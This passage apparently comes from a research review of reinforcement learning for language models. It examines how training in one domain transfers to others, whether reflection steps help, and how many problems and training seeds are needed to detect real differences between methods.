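Training on knowledge questions didn't help even with other knowledge questions. The model earned 71% more reward by the end of training, but its scores fell on four of the five knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that such tasks share no method that a model could learn.

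To test this idea, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each reasoning step, for example as planning, carrying out a step or verifying. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains:

difference = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. Identical mixes score 0. Mathematics and code scored 0.18, mathematics and knowledge 0.29, and code and knowledge 0.69. This fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But the measure gives the same number in both directions, so it can't explain why code training did so little for mathematics.

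The loss outside the training domain also depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. The model trained on mathematics improved on eight of the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, but its average accuracy on them fell by 1.81 points. The average counts every problem equally, and a fall of 7.3 points on FinBench outweighed the gains. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. That average includes a jump from 20.1% to 53.5% on MedQA, which looks more like a change in how the model answers than a gain in medical knowledge.

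The gap between domains was steadier, at 4.9 points in the original mathematics run, 5.1 with Llama and 5.2 with a different RL algorithm. Ordinary RL therefore tends to help most on tasks close to its training data, and the strongest transfer in the controlled runs was from mathematics to code.

### From arithmetic to Python

A model trained only on GSM8K's arithmetic problems also got better at programming in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared ways to correct for small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights. They kept the rest of the recipe the same and trained each variant with three random seeds.

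The untrained model scored 44.5% on HumanEval. Reinforcement learning without correction raised this to 48.4%, and the paper's correction raised it to 53.3%. One variant showed no gain, ending at 44.3%. The standard deviation between seeds reached 3.6 points. MBPP scores changed less, from 33.4% to between 32.5% and 36.1%. The best variant on HumanEval also gained 3.2 points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, so the benefit wasn't limited to code.

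SimuAgent's gain of 3.44 points on HumanEval is smaller than the differences between these numerical corrections. It is a gain over plain GRPO, so it already excludes the benefit of ordinary RL. But reflection may make RL more effective by producing more successful attempts to learn from. The extra gain would then appear wherever RL's gains usually appear, and a larger gain in code than in general knowledge would not show anything specific to reflection.

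### From a command line to other environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports much stronger transfer. Its models learn to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent's action, such as the text that a command prints. In one experiment, the team trained a model with RL on command-line data alone, then tested its predictions in three other environments. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and scored it out of 100.

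| Environment | Before RL | After RL on command-line data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

Between 35% and 83% of the command-line gain carried over, compared with about 15% of plain GRPO's gain from Simulink to Modelica. The Qwen team attributes this to RL strengthening general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. However, the gains elsewhere appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early for a model to have learned much about search engines from shell commands. It may have learned what a good prediction looks like, since format is one of the five qualities that GPT-5.2 scores. The task also stayed the same, because the model was always predicting the next output.

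In a second experiment, the team tested the same model on agent tasks, with no training beyond the RL on prediction. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.5% to 67.9%. On BFCL V4 it rose from 62.3% to 71.3%, although the training had included no function calls. This agrees with Early Experience, where learning to predict the results of actions helped about as much as learning to reflect on them.

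The models trained without a separate reflection step still check their own reasoning. In 129 predictions, Qwen-AgentWorld interrupted its reasoning with "Wait!" 1,347 times. Comparing RL with and without a reflection step therefore measures only what the step adds to the reflection the models already do.

### Studying a textbook

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* has a better set of controls for far transfer. All its models start from the same 35-billion-parameter model and train on proof problems, but they differ in how they use a textbook. One version looks things up as it works. Three others receive fixed extracts before they start, and one has no book. The table shows their scores on the two benchmarks outside mathematics:

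| RL training | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | CL-bench (learning from the prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 14.8% |
| No textbook | 48.6% | 16.2% |
| Most relevant sections supplied | 49.9% | 15.5% |
| Sections supplied in book order | 49.4% | 14.9% |
| The problem's own section supplied | 48.2% | 14.4% |
| Model looks things up itself | 51.9% | 17.1% |

The headline gains, 1.7 points on the search benchmark and 2.3 on CL-bench, compare the last row with the untrained model. Compared with RL without a textbook, the gains are 3.3 and 0.9 points. So more than half of the headline gain on CL-bench came from RL on proofs and didn't require learning to study. On the search benchmark, ordinary RL slightly lowered the score, and only the model that looked things up finished above its starting point.

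The comparison still isn't quite fair, because that model also received extra reward for opening the book and lost credit for wasteful searches, while the other versions were rewarded only for correct proofs. Every trained version also did worse than the untrained model on CL-bench's tasks about following a procedure, so the gain wasn't general.

### Several solutions instead of reflection

Kang and colleagues suspected that long reasoning chains help because they show a model several ways to solve each problem. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea without reflection in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. Before RL, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on its own correct solutions, written with different strategies such as working backwards. With the same total number of examples, training on 16 solutions to each of 463 problems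 gave results after RL that were about 7% better, in relative terms, than training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems.

The benefit also reached MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories:

| Training | Murder mysteries | Where objects are | Assigning people to teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| RL | 53.2% | 46.2% | 23.5% |
| 64 solutions per problem, then RL | 57.4% | 46.0% | 38.6% |

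Plain RL changed these scores by −2.2 to +2.7 points. Adding varied solutions raised the team score by a further 15.1 points, far more than any reflection method in these experiments gained in a distant domain. Better formatting could explain some of this gain, and the reported errors include variation between repeated tests but not between repeated training runs. Still, a reflection method that shows a model many solutions should have to outperform this simpler alternative.

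### What a fair test of reflection needs

The most important control is the same RL without reflection, from the same starting model and on the same problems. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) shows why with a method that returns to the turn where an attempt went wrong and tries again with a reflection. Without the reflection, the method performed about as well as the ordinary RL it was built on, so returning to the right turn was not enough by itself to improve on it. ACT's experiments included similar controls, but not for mathematics or science.

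The two versions should also use the same amount of compute, since a plain RL run could use reflection's extra tokens and attempts for more practice. Matching the number of training steps isn't enough if each step takes more compute with reflection.

When a trained model gets a second attempt, a plain retry is needed as a baseline. In *DecompGym* (2026), models design algorithms for optimisation problems, and 119 of 972 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119, while one fresh attempt without reflection solved 67. After ten attempts in total, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 problems to seven, so the measured benefit depends on how many attempts each method gets.

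Plain retries can do as well as retries with reflection. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that plain retries solved none of the failed questions, but in *VRL-Bench* (2026) an agent without reflections improved from 36% on the first trial to 50% on the fifth. With its reflections always in view, the agent was ahead by a point or two in the middle trials and finished at 49%.

Finally, a study must vary feedback quality while keeping the tasks the same, as in the Simulink experiment proposed above. Researchers could also give one group feedback from the wrong attempt. If that group improved as much as a group given the correct feedback, the benefit would come from the extra text or the extra attempt, not from the diagnosis.

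### How many problems and training runs

A true difference of two standard errors reaches the usual threshold for significance in only about half of all experiments. To detect it in four out of five, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Using Wang's rule for two models that answer the same questions once each, the number of problems needed is about

N = 7.8 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The number of training runs needed for each method is about

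k = 15.7 × σ² ÷ d²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, in the same units as d.

| Requirement | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, if accuracy is near 50% | 2,200 | 19,600 |
| Problems, if accuracy is near 90% | 780 | 7,100 |
| Runs per method, if seeds vary by 1 point | 2 | 16 |
| Runs per method, if seeds vary by 2.5 points | 11 | 98 |
| Runs per method, if seeds vary by 5 points | 44 | 392 |

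The smallest number of runs is probably too low, because two runs give a very poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds. A typical spread on HumanEval was 2.5 points in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. A spread of 5 points fits the run counts in *What Broke & Why*, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports a larger one, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points for one model on a mathematics test.

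A comparison needs both enough problems and enough training runs, because the choice of problems and the differences between runs are separate sources of error. By the first formula, the smallest difference we can reliably detect is about 11 points on HumanEval and about 1.2 points on MMLU, before counting any variation between seeds. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. The 7.5 points that *SRPO* lost there without reflection could easily be due to chance.

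Larger tests help with both problems. Yu and colleagues combined five benchmarks outside mathematics, with 5,489 questions, and the spread between seeds was below 1 point for most of their variants. Using the same seeds for both methods, so that they get the same problems in the same order, could further reduce the number of runs needed. Showing that reflection helps code more than mathematics takes roughly twice as many runs, because it compares two gains, each with its own error.

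### The closest existing experiments

*REFLEX* (2026) meets most of these conditions, though on a small problem. A language model, the actor, tries to control Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum, while a critic reads evidence of what went wrong. The researchers gave the critic real evidence, shuffled evidence or no evidence, and also ran the actor without a critic. Every version had the same limit on model calls, and each comparison used ten matched seeds.

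With real evidence, the system reached the target in 9.2 fewer calls than with shuffled evidence, 4.0 fewer than with a blank and 4.8 fewer than without a critic. Learning was therefore slower with wrong evidence than with none. Reflection saved attempts, as it did in *DecompGym*, but by the end the system with the critic was not significantly better than the one without it (p = 0.18).

*REFLEX* separately tested supplying lessons from a fixed memory, either as text or as code. Results with either format did not differ significantly from results without memory. The test doesn't show whether training a model to reflect would have helped it on other tasks or domains.

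*RMSWeb* (2026) fine-tuned two web agents with the same recipe, but used reflection to collect the training data for only one of them. That agent was about as accurate as the other on two benchmarks and 5.3 points more accurate on the third. It also needed 13% to 20% fewer steps on the tasks it completed. Shi and colleagues controlled better for retries by training a version that made two attempts without reflection, but they tested it only on the kinds of task used in training.

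*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) keeps one RL recipe, varies the kind of prompt and the kind of reward, and measures transfer in both directions between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks. This design could be extended to distant tasks, and adding a reflection step to half of the runs would test whether reflection changes the transfer. None of the reflection experiments described here combines a test in another domain with matched compute, several training seeds, plain retries and varied feedback.
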